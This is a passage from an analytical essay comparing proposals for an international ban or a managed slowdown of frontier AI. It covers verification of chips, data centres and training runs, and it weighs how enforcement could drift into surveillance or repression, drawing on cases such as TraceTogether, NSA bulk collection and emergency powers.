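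Alexander also argues that much of this regulation already exists. By his account, the Trump administration quietly imposed rules in January 2026 that make chipmakers check the identity of their customers and their customers' customers, certify the physical security of the sites and send chips to an outside laboratory for testing. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes the rule of 13 January, whose main effect was to loosen controls. The government used to presume it would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China, and it now decides case by case.

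The conditions Alexander lists thus came with permission for a trade the government used to block, and he himself calls them part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. A company that sold only to American data centres would not need such a licence. The rule is good evidence that chipmakers can handle this kind of paperwork, and that the government can introduce it without much public alarm. It is weaker evidence that the United States already accepts Plan A's requirement, a register of every large buyer at home as well as abroad.

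### Data centres

The largest data centres are very hard to hide. One with hundreds of thousands of AI chips uses about as much electricity as a small city and needs transmission lines that show up in public satellite images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be hard to find.

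Their treaty nevertheless sets the limit at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any larger cluster would have to sit in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Owners could keep their chips, but a company with a small cluster might have to move it to a shared site and use it remotely. Inspectors would work on site at first, with tamper-proof cameras and meters for power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun declared jobs to check that the operator had described them truthfully.

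Finding the small clusters would be closer to police work. The authors suggest searching sales records, interviewing air-conditioning technicians, paying owners who come forward, and running stings in which officers pose as chip dealers. The treaty text allows 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but an appendix on implementation allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Very few individuals own that much hardware, so this layer of monitoring would mostly affect cloud companies, start-ups and universities.

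If a treaty member suspected a secret site, it could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and until then officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. But an inspection would need the consensus of the Executive Council, whose founding members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers, who are promised asylum under the treaty.

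Plan A would gather chips into registered "whitesites", which the other country's auditors could inspect. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. Plan A is supposed to achieve its aims within a decade or two, so it can skip the search for the last small clusters. A ban with no end date could last long enough for a country to gain that advantage from hidden chips.

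Some of the inspection technology does not exist yet. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, governments could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years with serious effort, though some other AI activities would be harder to check. One scheme would install special-purpose verification devices in data centres and run the checks in a facility that both sides had verified.

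Plan A would also let either the United States or China act on what it finds by halting the plan's chips at any time. The chips would eventually carry cryptographic software for this, with cruder kill switches until that is ready. Critics object that each government could then cripple the other's economy, and that the plan has no agreed procedure for settling a dispute before that happens. Radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would have no equally clear signal that an AI project had become dangerous. The Plan A team reply that they debated how much structure to impose and chose a loose arrangement. They say they would adopt a better one if someone proposed it, and that even the loose version improves on the present situation.

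The critics' most serious privacy objection also concerns data centres. As they read the plan, optical taps would let governments see what the chips were processing, including people's questions to AI systems and the answers. If people came to use AI for most of their business, politics and private life, the taps would let governments monitor nearly everything they did.

Plan A promises consumers "zero data retention", meaning providers keep no record of their conversations. The critics note that the full guarantee would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 million could run with a partial guarantee and up to 100 billion with none. They also complain that the plan has elaborate mechanisms to stop countries from cheating on chips, but nothing comparable to stop a government from dropping the privacy rule.

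The Plan A team answer that surveillance would probably be worse on most other paths, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how it worked. They add that the plan would still work if far more AI use were private. Alexander points out that companies already read some conversations. For example, months before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities to the shooter's use of ChatGPT. That example is less reassuring than he suggests, because officials today generally have to get such records from the company, and they could skip that step if they had a tap of their own.

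Better engineering might remove much of the conflict. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines a design in which confidential data never leaves the monitored building, even in encrypted form, and inspectors learn only what both sides agreed to disclose. Engineers could in principle add it to existing hardware with off-the-shelf parts. If it worked, it would come close to a risk-superior option in Wiener's sense. The design is so far described in a working paper, and its designers are inviting others to look for flaws.

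### Training runs and open models

Inspectors inside a data centre need a rule for telling permitted work from forbidden work. Scher and colleagues would prefer a rule about what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They use the number of operations in the training run instead:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an official whitelist.
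- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Further training of models that predate the treaty may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the treaty would have forbidden it. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill starts at a threshold ten times higher than the treaty's ceiling. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that could go unmonitored, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years, so a hobbyist would not cross either limit by accident. The limits would affect AI developers and some well-funded academic groups, and the technical body could exempt work such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

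Plan A relies more on disclosure. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts about their work, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database. They would also have to be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed to be running.

Open-weight models are a special problem because anyone can download their trained parameters, or weights, and run them. The MIRI treaty would leave existing ones in circulation, since nobody can recall them. Plan A would stop companies from training new ones after 2030. Alexander accepts that this is a real loss of freedom. He says that nobody would search computers for old models, and that rising training costs or security fears may end open releases anyway. In return, the plan would require companies to publish the research behind their models, so that any firm with enough compute could build something comparable. He admits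 that a less idealistic government could adopt the prohibition without the publication rule.

Critics reply that open models let a small company run AI on machines it controls. They compare this to strong encryption, which protects even people who never use it. If only a few suspicious people used private tools, the police could treat using them as a sign of guilt.

Checking that nobody is training a new model is much easier than checking that nobody is using an old one for something dangerous. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously able to contribute much to creating superintelligence, so the treaty could let people keep using them. AI has advanced since then. Once models can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would have to monitor how people use them as well as how companies train them, and Scher and colleagues expect those controls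 to be more invasive. A later ban would therefore probably need to be more intrusive from the start.

### How the burden grows

Researchers keep finding ways to train AI more efficiently. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued under a ban, a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP would permit more capable models every year. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to look for clusters about a third the size of the previous year's.

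The following arithmetic is illustrative. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is about as large as the biggest runs of 2025. An H100 can perform almost 10^15 operations per second, and at 40% of full speed it performs about 1.25 × 10^22 in a year. The run therefore takes about 40,000 chip-years, meaning 40,000 H100s working for one year. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time until *N* chip-years are enough is

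*t* = ln(40,000 / *N*) / ln *r*.

| Chip-years that would be enough | Years until then, at a threefold annual fall | Years until then, at a sixfold annual fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 5.9 |

At the threefold rate, a hundred chips could do the work of 40,000 after five and a half years. After about seven years, the run would fit on a 16-chip cluster, which the treaty leaves unmonitored. The hardware would also cost less. At 2025 prices, 40,000 H100s would cost about $1.25 billion. If the price of a given amount of computing power also fell by 30% a year, the rate Alexander gives, equipment equal to 100 H100s would cost about $450,000 after five and a half years.

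Detection methods would also have to change. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 chips, somewhat useful for 1,000 and not useful for 100. For clusters of 100, they turn to inspections, interviews, sting operations and surveillance of the black market. In the threefold case, inspectors would make that shift within about five years.

The calculation does not show that a run of this size would produce superintelligence. If superintelligence took 100 times as much compute, every date in the threefold column would be about four years later. A ban might also slow progress, because researchers can see the value of some ideas only by testing them on large models. But progress sometimes comes in jumps. By one estimate, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly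 two years of ordinary progress.

### From machines to people

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because of this trend. They say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but that if a treaty limited only compute, algorithms could keep improving until consumer computers were enough for dangerous AI. Their treaty would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, more efficient AI chips and new ways to make those chips. Officials would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

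The number of people affected depends on how broadly officials define the group to be monitored. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Millions, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments would probably concentrate on the thousands or tens of thousands with the skills to contribute.

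Under the treaty, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted subjects, or who now work on something close to them, though the person's own government could send an observer. Officials could also track where these people worked and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Each country would have to set penalties strong enough to deter violations. In a footnote, the authors suggest that governments might consider extending the concept of crimes against humanity to deliberate attempts to build superintelligence.

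One cited precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. The United States remained a democracy under that law, which counts against the idea that any control on research leads to tyranny. But American courts never settled whether the law is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to explain how the hydrogen bomb works. Nuclear weapons research also had few civilian uses, whereas general-purpose AI research is the basis of a large industry. Officials would often have to decide whether a better medical model was also a step toward a better general one.

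Critics of a ban argue that restricting research shifts monitoring from machines to people. An inspector can count chips without learning anything about the engineer who installed them, but enforcing a ban on research means finding out what someone is working on, who they discuss it with and what they tell their students. Under the MIRI treaty, the head of the technical body could widen the definition of restricted research immediately if delay posed a security risk, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. A government could also use such powers to silence people for other reasons.

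Plan A's main response to falling compute requirements is to try to finish before they matter. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that agreements between rivals who don't trust each other will become impossible once academic hardware can train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few computers. Alexander writes there that some easy measures could slow progress in chips and algorithms, but that stopping it entirely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown.

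Plan A requires companies to publish their research, which the MIRI treaty would often forbid. The post *total research transparency would be nice* supports this requirement, arguing that people could learn which practices are frightening and stop them. Publication would also give each improvement to anyone running a secret project, and some people who want stricter measures think Plan A does far too little to stop dangerous ideas from spreading. Its authors reply that they do try to slow algorithmic progress, and that limiting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.

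The problem is worst for a ban with no end date. Suppose research controls worked well and cut the annual improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold. In the example above, 100 chip-years would be enough after about 15 years, and a single chip-year after about 26. Controls this effective would help a ten-year ban a lot, but an indefinite ban would need a nearly complete halt in research, or inspectors would eventually have to look for individual computers. Opponents of an indefinite pause can therefore grant that monitoring chips is harmless today and still expect oppressive enforcement later.

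### Phones and laptops

Neither proposal calls for inspecting ordinary phones or laptops at the start. Alexander cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. He argues that even the Chinese government could not do that secretly. Consumer chips are also poorly suited to training because they have little memory and the connections between them are slow. The largest successful training run on scattered hardware has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used dedicated AI chips.

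That estimate describes present conditions. Plan A predicts trouble if the world's stock of consumer hardware roughly doubles, which at present rates would happen in the mid-2030s. Better algorithms could have the same effect sooner. If the compute needed to train a model as capable as today's fell threefold each year, the share of the world's devices required would drop from 5–10% to about 0.02–0.04% after five years. With several billion devices in use, that would still be around a million devices, and linking them would be difficult, but the project would be less conspicuous than the one Alexander has in mind.

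The Plan A team would respond by regulating manufacturers. Governments might limit the production of consumer chips through tradable permits, or require designs that cannot train AI. Buyers would pay more for a while, but they would not need a licence and nobody would examine what was on their machines. These rules would not affect devices people already owned, which would stay in use for years.

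Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they say that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. Their treaty includes no method for it. If the research restrictions failed, the treaty's members would have to either give up the ban or build the kind of surveillance that Scher and colleagues reject.

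## How enforcement could turn into repression, and what could prevent it

Enforcement could become repressive long before inspectors had reason to look at private laptops. Officials might use inspection data to pursue critics, or a ruler might take over the agency that holds it. A government might claim emergency powers to enforce the ban and then keep them. It might also adopt a plan's controls but leave out the provisions meant to spread power. These abuses depend on different decisions by different people, so a safeguard against one may not prevent another.

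### New uses for old data

Inspection data can serve repression only if inspectors collect information that identifies people, somebody keeps it, and officials with another purpose get hold of it. The last step may not require a new law, as Singapore's TraceTogether system showed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The system used a phone app or a small token to record which users had been near one another. The government had stressed that it would use the data only for contact tracing, the South China Morning Post reported. But on 4 January 2021 a junior minister, Desmond Tan, told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). The ordinary criminal procedure code already let them obtain any data.

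Four days later the government acknowledged its "error" in not having said so (*Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, 2021). It then wrote a law limiting police use to seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping and rape. Officials who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. By then, more than 80% of the population had the app or token (*Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act*, 2021). In April 2022 the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the police had requested the data only once, for a murder in May 2020 (*Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, 2022). The government later dismantled the system and by 1 February 2024 had deleted all the data except the murder-case records, which the police will keep indefinitely (*Discontinuation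 of TraceTogether and SafeEntry*, 2024).

These figures come from the government, but they describe a system whose use spread once and then shrank. A register of AI chips would be much less tempting to the police than TraceTogether was, since they could learn almost nothing from it about a murder suspect. The optical taps that critics of Plan A fear would be more tempting, because people's questions to an AI system reveal more than a record of whom they stood near. Singapore also had to make its new limits override every other law. A promise in an AI treaty about how governments will use inspection data would need the same legal force in each country.

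In the American case, officials stretched a legal power. David Medine, who chaired the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, described this to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting phone records in bulk on the president's authority. From May 2006 it relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The government used that provision to collect nearly all the call records of certain phone companies. The records included the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said.

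Analysts could start a search only from a number that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism, but they could then follow calls outward for three steps. If each phone had been in contact with 100 others, with no overlap, a single search would reach about a million phones. From 2012, software ran these searches automatically and put the results in a second database, which analysts could search without having to show reasonable grounds again.

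Medine's board found no significant intentional misuse of the programme. It also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. Congress ended bulk collection under Section 215, effective 29 November 2015. After that, the government had to name a specific person, account, address or device when it requested phone records, according to an official statement published by the national-security site Lawfare.

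Opponents of an AI ban can point out that a democracy collected records on much of its population for 14 years, with little to show for it. Supporters can reply that it then stopped without having become a police state. Data-centre inspections differ from the phone programme, which collected records about individuals. The NSA could also keep its programme secret, whereas a foreign government would help run AI inspections and so would know about them. The wording of the law is a closer parallel. If officials could stretch "relevant" to cover nearly every call, they could also stretch "restricted research" or "warning signs". Drafters could prevent this by defining such terms using measurable quantities, such as the number of chips or operations.

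### Capture of the enforcers

People who want to use an enforcement agency for other ends could take control of it. They could do this only if the agency had powers worth taking and they could choose its leaders or command its staff. Bostrom thought a world government might be especially prone to drift from the public interest because it would be so far removed from the people it governed. He also said special interest groups could capture it. With AI, large companies might persuade the agency to write rules that keep out smaller competitors. That would be corruption rather than tyranny, but it would leave advanced AI in fewer hands.

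Rulers who dismantle democracies usually capture existing institutions by appointing their own people, and they could do the same to a national AI inspectorate. *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, a study by researchers at the Israel Democracy Institute, traces such takeovers in five formerly stable democracies. Hugo Chávez, elected president of Venezuela in 1998, quickly gained control of the courts, the prosecutors and the electoral authority once he had a new constitution. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party presented itself as pro-democratic during its first term while putting loyalists into the police, the prosecution service and the civil service.

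However, a ruler who already controls the police and the courts gains little from a list of data centres, and only the power that a ban adds counts against it. The switch that would let governments halt AI chips under Plan A would add more. Once newspapers, banks and opposition parties depend on AI, a ruler who could cut off individual customers could quietly punish them. Engineers could reduce this danger by building switches that stop a whole site, so that using one would also hurt the ruler's supporters. Lawmakers could protect staff who refuse unlawful orders and divide the power to appoint the agency's leaders.

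### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

Many constitutions let leaders bypass parliament or suspend rights during a crisis. These powers outlast the crisis if nobody outside the executive can end them, or if leaders keep finding new crises to justify them. A pandemic eventually subsides, but the danger that justifies an AI ban lasts as long as anybody could build the forbidden system. A government that enforced the ban through emergency powers would therefore have no obvious date on which to give them up.

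The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 to test whether democracies decline more often under a state of emergency. They measured decline with ratings from the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which draws on the judgments of more than 3,000 country experts. The ratings showed 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down, as they explained in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). After adjusting for other influences, including economic development and inequality, they found that democracies were more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The first edition of their paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59%, and the second, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put it at 75%.

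These are relative increases on a fairly small risk. Fifty-four cases among 60 democracies over 43 years come to about 2% per country per year, or somewhat more because some of the countries were not democracies for the whole period. If the yearly risk were 2% without an emergency, a 75% increase would raise it to 3.5%. Over ten years, the chance of erosion would rise from about 18% to about 30%.

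That calculation assumes that emergencies cause the whole difference, but the study shows only a correlation. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make it worse. A leader who intends to dismantle democracy has a motive to declare an emergency. A coup attempt or an insurgency can also produce both the emergency and the decline. Adjusting for wealth and inequality doesn't rule out either explanation. Lührmann and Rooney also report that 86% of the democracies that declined significantly during an emergency ended up collapsing. That figure means little without the collapse rate for declines outside emergencies, which could be nearly as high.

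In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Patrick Peltz of the University of Hamburg analyzed consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. He found that democratic decline was associated with emergencies declared over domestic events that people had caused, but found no such association for natural disasters. If emergency powers caused decline by themselves, emergencies over floods and earthquakes should have led to it too, so the nature of the crisis or the aims of the leader probably matter more. An AI emergency would resemble the more dangerous kind, because it would involve smugglers, secret laboratories and disobedient researchers, and a leader could describe all of them as enemies.

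The Israel Democracy Institute's five cases show how emergency powers can persist. Hungary has been under successive and sometimes overlapping states of emergency since 2015, first over migration, then COVID-19, then the war in Ukraine, and the powers often had nothing to do with the crisis. Turkey's emergency lasted from 2016 to 2018. According to Good Authority, the government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. It also pushed through a new constitution that let Erdoğan keep ruling by decree after the emergency ended. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and ordered the army to seize the parliament building. He failed the same night because crowds and parliamentary staff resisted and some of the security forces hesitated.

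The institute selected all five countries because their democracies had declined, so the cases can't show how often emergency powers do this kind of harm. None of the five has become totalitarian in the sense used here, so even if emergencies do cause democratic decline, the evidence covers only the path from democracy to authoritarian rule, not the further steps to totalitarianism.

A ban might also strengthen the coercive parts of the state without any formal emergency. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three ways terrorism might weaken democracy. It tentatively puts less weight on emergency powers than on the other two, the growth of a repressive state apparatus and the rise of a populist politics hostile to democratic competition. If the same holds for AI, a government could issue no emergency decrees and still build up an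 enforcement service that a later government would find useful for repression.

### Adopting half of a plan

Governments seldom adopt an outside group's whole proposal. A government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and drop the parts that spread it, as Alexander admits of the open-weight ban and the publication rule. This can happen through ordinary bargaining, without a coup or crisis, when officials prefer some clauses and nobody with a veto insists on the rest.

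Plan A is supposed to give Congress, as well as the president, control over the pace of AI, and to give smaller countries a share of compute in return for joining. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. But if a government kept the register, the halt switch and the ban on open models while dropping the publication rule and the compute shares, one or two companies and the officials supervising them could end up with most of the world's advanced AI.

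The American chip export rules of January 2026 are a mild example. According to Alexander, chipmakers must certify that their customers will tell the US government before disclosing the weights of any model trained on the chips. This condition and the identity checks resemble the controls in Plan A, but the export rules include nothing like the plan's measures for spreading access. Alexander expects most of the plan's unwelcome controls to be introduced anyway, for worse reasons, and he counts this in the plan's favour. This is a good argument for the complete plan, but not for a version that adds to the controls and omits the access measures.

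Negotiators could prevent some of this by tying the clauses together. For example, the ban on open models could take effect only once the publication rule is in force, and lapse if anyone repeals that rule. Smaller countries could refuse to hand over their chip records until they receive their share of compute. A later legislature could still undo the link, but only by a public vote.

### Monitoring only large facilities

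The simplest safeguard is to collect very little data. If inspectors monitor only large data centres and do not read what the chips process, their records will be mostly about companies, and the police will find little in them to reuse. This limit does not stop a government from adopting the inspections but dropping every measure that spreads power.

This protection also weakens as dangerous projects come to need fewer chips. Alexander compares chip rules to the rules for Xanax, but he also notes that bans on cocaine led to no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and sniffer dogs at airports. The Xanax rules apply mainly to registered businesses that want to stay in business, whereas police enforcing the cocaine ban search for small packages hidden by individuals. An AI ban would begin much like the Xanax rules, but it would become more like the cocaine ban if a dangerous training run could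 fit in somebody's garage.

Advocates of a ban often cite arms control as evidence that narrow enforcement is safe. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that banning one more technology would no more plunge the world into totalitarianism than nuclear arms treaties did. Governments already ban chemical weapons, and the proposed treaty would stop governments from building superintelligence too. A companion page, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, cites the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as precedents for verification, and accepts military force as a last resort against a country that goes ahead. The analogy does show that states can restrict a dangerous technology for decades without disrupting most citizens' lives. It is limited mainly because AI chips have far more civilian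 uses than enriched uranium or nerve gas. Hardly any business needs weapons-grade uranium, so inspectors can treat its presence as suspicious, but hospitals, banks and film studios may have good reasons to rent thousands of AI chips. AI inspectors would have to supervise much more of the economy and distinguish forbidden work from permitted work on the same machines. The advocates also acknowledge that the comparison holds only if governments act soon, because in ten years people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop.

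### Structured transparency

Bostrom suggests a technical safeguard he calls "structured transparency". The monitoring system would run only if several independent parties agreed, and each official would see only the information they legitimately needed, with names and other details removed where possible. Inspectors at a data centre, for example, might learn only whether a training run stayed under the legal limit.

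This mainly protects against the reuse of data, because officials can't pass on data they never received. It also makes the system harder to capture, since a new ruler would have to win over every party whose permission it requires. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental technical barrier to a system that does its official job well and is "somewhat resistant" to other uses, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

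The design can't stop a government from changing it. During an emergency, leaders could order engineers to remove the restrictions, or could build a cruder system alongside it. Requiring several permissions also weakens the ban, because if any party can stop the system, a party that wants to cheat can stop it too. Allowing a majority to overrule the objector would fix that problem but would also make the system easier to misuse.

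### Control shared between rivals

Plan A and the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues both divide control between the United States and China. Neither government could easily capture the whole system, because the other would notice and have strong reasons to object. This division is probably the best protection against a single world ruler, and it does not depend on either government having good intentions.

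Shared control does much less to protect each country's own citizens. China and the United States would each object if the other secretly trained a forbidden model, but neither would have much reason to object if the other used inspection records against domestic dissidents. Shared control therefore does almost nothing to limit domestic reuse of the data, and it doesn't prevent either government from extending its own emergency powers.

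Rivals may also collude. The two governments might agree to ignore each other's abuses, to keep advanced AI from everyone else, or to exempt their own military projects. Bostrom's scheme depends on the parties being independent, and two superpowers that run a joint monopoly have interests in common. Suppose that each party would agree to a given abuse with probability *p*, and that *ρ* is the correlation between their decisions. The probability that both agree is then

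*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 10% and the decisions are independent, the probability is 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, it rises to 5.5%. If the two parties always make the same decision, it is 10%, so the second party adds no protection.

The Cold War gives some reason to doubt that the United States and China would collude for long, since great powers that cooperate on one matter usually keep competing on others. But a ban would remove one of the things they compete over, and both would benefit from keeping third countries weak. Adding countries to the governing body would help if they had different interests and could see the inspection results for themselves, but adding ten allies of the same superpower would make little difference.

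### Expiry dates

If a power has an expiry date, the people who want to keep it must organise a vote, rather than the people who want to end it. This directly addresses emergency powers that drag on, and it gives lawmakers a regular occasion to notice when only half of a plan is in force.

The phone-records programme shows how weak expiry dates can be on their own. Until early 2006, President George W. Bush authorised the collection for only 30 to 45 days at a time, which implies more than 30 renewals. The surveillance court then renewed its orders about every 90 days. Medine testified that Congress also twice postponed the expiry of Section 215 while the programme was running. Renewal had become routine, and few people outside the government knew there was anything to object to. The provision was due to expire again on 1 June 2015, and the digital-rights group EFF pointed out that year that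 this forced Congress to vote on it. By then the public knew about the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

Singapore's law set no expiry date. It left a minister to decide when the country no longer needed the tracing systems, and he did so in January 2024, almost three years after parliament passed the law. Hungary's leaders went from one emergency to the next. An expiry date is therefore of little use against a captured legislature, which can renew the powers, and it doesn't prevent officials from misusing data before the date arrives. It also creates a risk for an AI ban, which would lapse if members failed to agree on a renewal, possibly when AI was more dangerous than when the ban began.

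### Courts and legislatures

Courts and legislatures can stop the reuse of data and the abuse of emergency powers if they know it is happening and remain independent. Peltz found that abuse of emergency provisions was less likely in countries with an independent high court and opposition parties able to investigate the government, and that the design of the provisions also mattered. This is again a correlation, and countries with strong courts tend to differ from others in many ways. But it fits the South Korean case, where people fought to keep parliament working.

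The American surveillance court had less effect than its formal powers suggest. It heard only from government lawyers, and no judge on it published an explanation of why Section 215 allowed bulk collection until August 2013, more than seven years after the first approval. Former judges told Medine's board that they would have made better decisions about new programmes if they had heard opposing views. The board recommended a panel of outside lawyers to argue for privacy in important cases. In 2015 the court let the NSA continue collecting during a 180-day transition, although an earlier ruling had found the programme unlawful, as the privacy group EPIC noted in *Intelligence Director Says NSA Access to Bulk Phone Record Data Will End* (2015). The new law provided for a transition, which gave the court some justification.

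Medine's board was another check that was not fully in place until late. Congress established it as an independent agency in 2007, but it did not have all five members until May 2013, and Medine took office five days before the first stories based on the leaks appeared. An AI inspectorate could have its watchdog in place before the first inspection, with access to classified records and a budget that the inspectorate does not control.

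This kind of review would be very uneven across the countries a ban has to cover. American courts might restrain American inspectors, but Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and neither country would readily let an international court overrule it on security. Courts don't protect against capture once a ruler has chosen the judges, as happened in Venezuela. They could also do little about a half-adopted plan, because a legislature that passes the controls but rejects the measures to spread power has usually broken no law.

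## Whether totalitarian rule would last

If the safeguards failed and enforcement grew into totalitarian rule, the damage would depend heavily on how long it lasted. No totalitarian regime has yet lasted a century, but that record is reassuring only if what ended earlier regimes would also end a future one.

### Why past regimes ended

Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did. Caplan infers that a more cautious Hitler would have stayed in power for life.

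Stalin and Mao were less expansionist, and both ruled until they died. Their regimes softened only under their successors. Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let the dissident writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn publish some of his work. The party's admission that Stalin had been a tyrant demoralised its most faithful members. The colleagues who later removed Khrushchev suppressed talk of past mistakes but did not bring back mass murder. By 1985 reliable veterans of the Stalin years were hard to find, and the party chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms snowballed. The Soviet Union broke up six years later. China changed faster. After Mao's death in 1976 and a brief power struggle, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised farming and turned a totalitarian state into an authoritarian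 one.

Caplan thinks totalitarian rule ended in the Soviet Union and China because new leaders, who could compare their countries with freer ones, were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. He rejects the common view that it ended because it did not work, since Stalin and Mao were most secure while they were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. More careful tyrants might have prevented the reforms. For example, the Politburo could have considered only hardliners for leader in 1985, and Mao could have executed Deng.

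Another explanation, from a contributor to Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, is that a founding dictator gets rid of anyone ruthless enough to threaten him, so his successors are milder than he was. North Korea might be an exception because its rulers come from one family, although another contributor, Alcorn, doubted that family succession selects for effective brutality.

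If comparison with free countries softened the successors, a world state would lose that influence because it would have no free neighbours. If purges softened them, a world state would tend to soften too. The historical record can't show which explanation is right, because both causes were at work in the Soviet Union and China. Caplan himself warns that there are very few cases, and that the collapses within the Soviet bloc were so interconnected that they count as roughly one.

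### What could remove these limits

A totalitarian world government would face no foreign army, and its officials would have no free country to envy. Caplan adds, following George Orwell's novel *1984*, that a few totalitarian states sharing the world could be nearly as stable. Officials in each would see only similar poverty abroad, and the threat of war would help keep them zealous. Even if an AI treaty left the United States and China as separate states, totalitarian officials would therefore have a better life abroad to compare with their own only while some prosperous country remained free.

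In Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), a preview of his chapter, Caplan wrote that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". Screening for loyalty might reveal a hidden sceptic rising through the party, which surveillance cameras can't do. A regime could use brain scans to find sceptics, or genetic tests to keep people inclined to critical thinking out of the party. It could also use drugs or genetic engineering to make the whole population docile, and might then need less violence than past regimes did. 80,000 Hours adds that machine learning may soon improve lie detection.

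If dictators lived longer, successions would be rarer. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao might still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. But *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators probably lose power in other ways before ageing ends their rule. Longer life would mainly help a ruler who, like Stalin, had already dealt with the other threats to his power.

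### The arithmetic of permanence

Suppose a regime has the same chance *p* of ending in every year. Its chance of lasting *t* years is then (1 − *p*)^*t*.

History gives only a rough idea of *p*. The Nazis ruled for 12 years, Mao for 27 and the Soviet Communists for 74, while North Korea's ruling family has ruled for 78 so far. That makes three endings in 191 years, or about one in 64 per year. If Soviet totalitarianism ended with Stalin's death, the figure rises to about one in 51. The table starts from a round one in 70, which assumes that regimes last slightly longer than these figures suggest.

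| Yearly chance of ending | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
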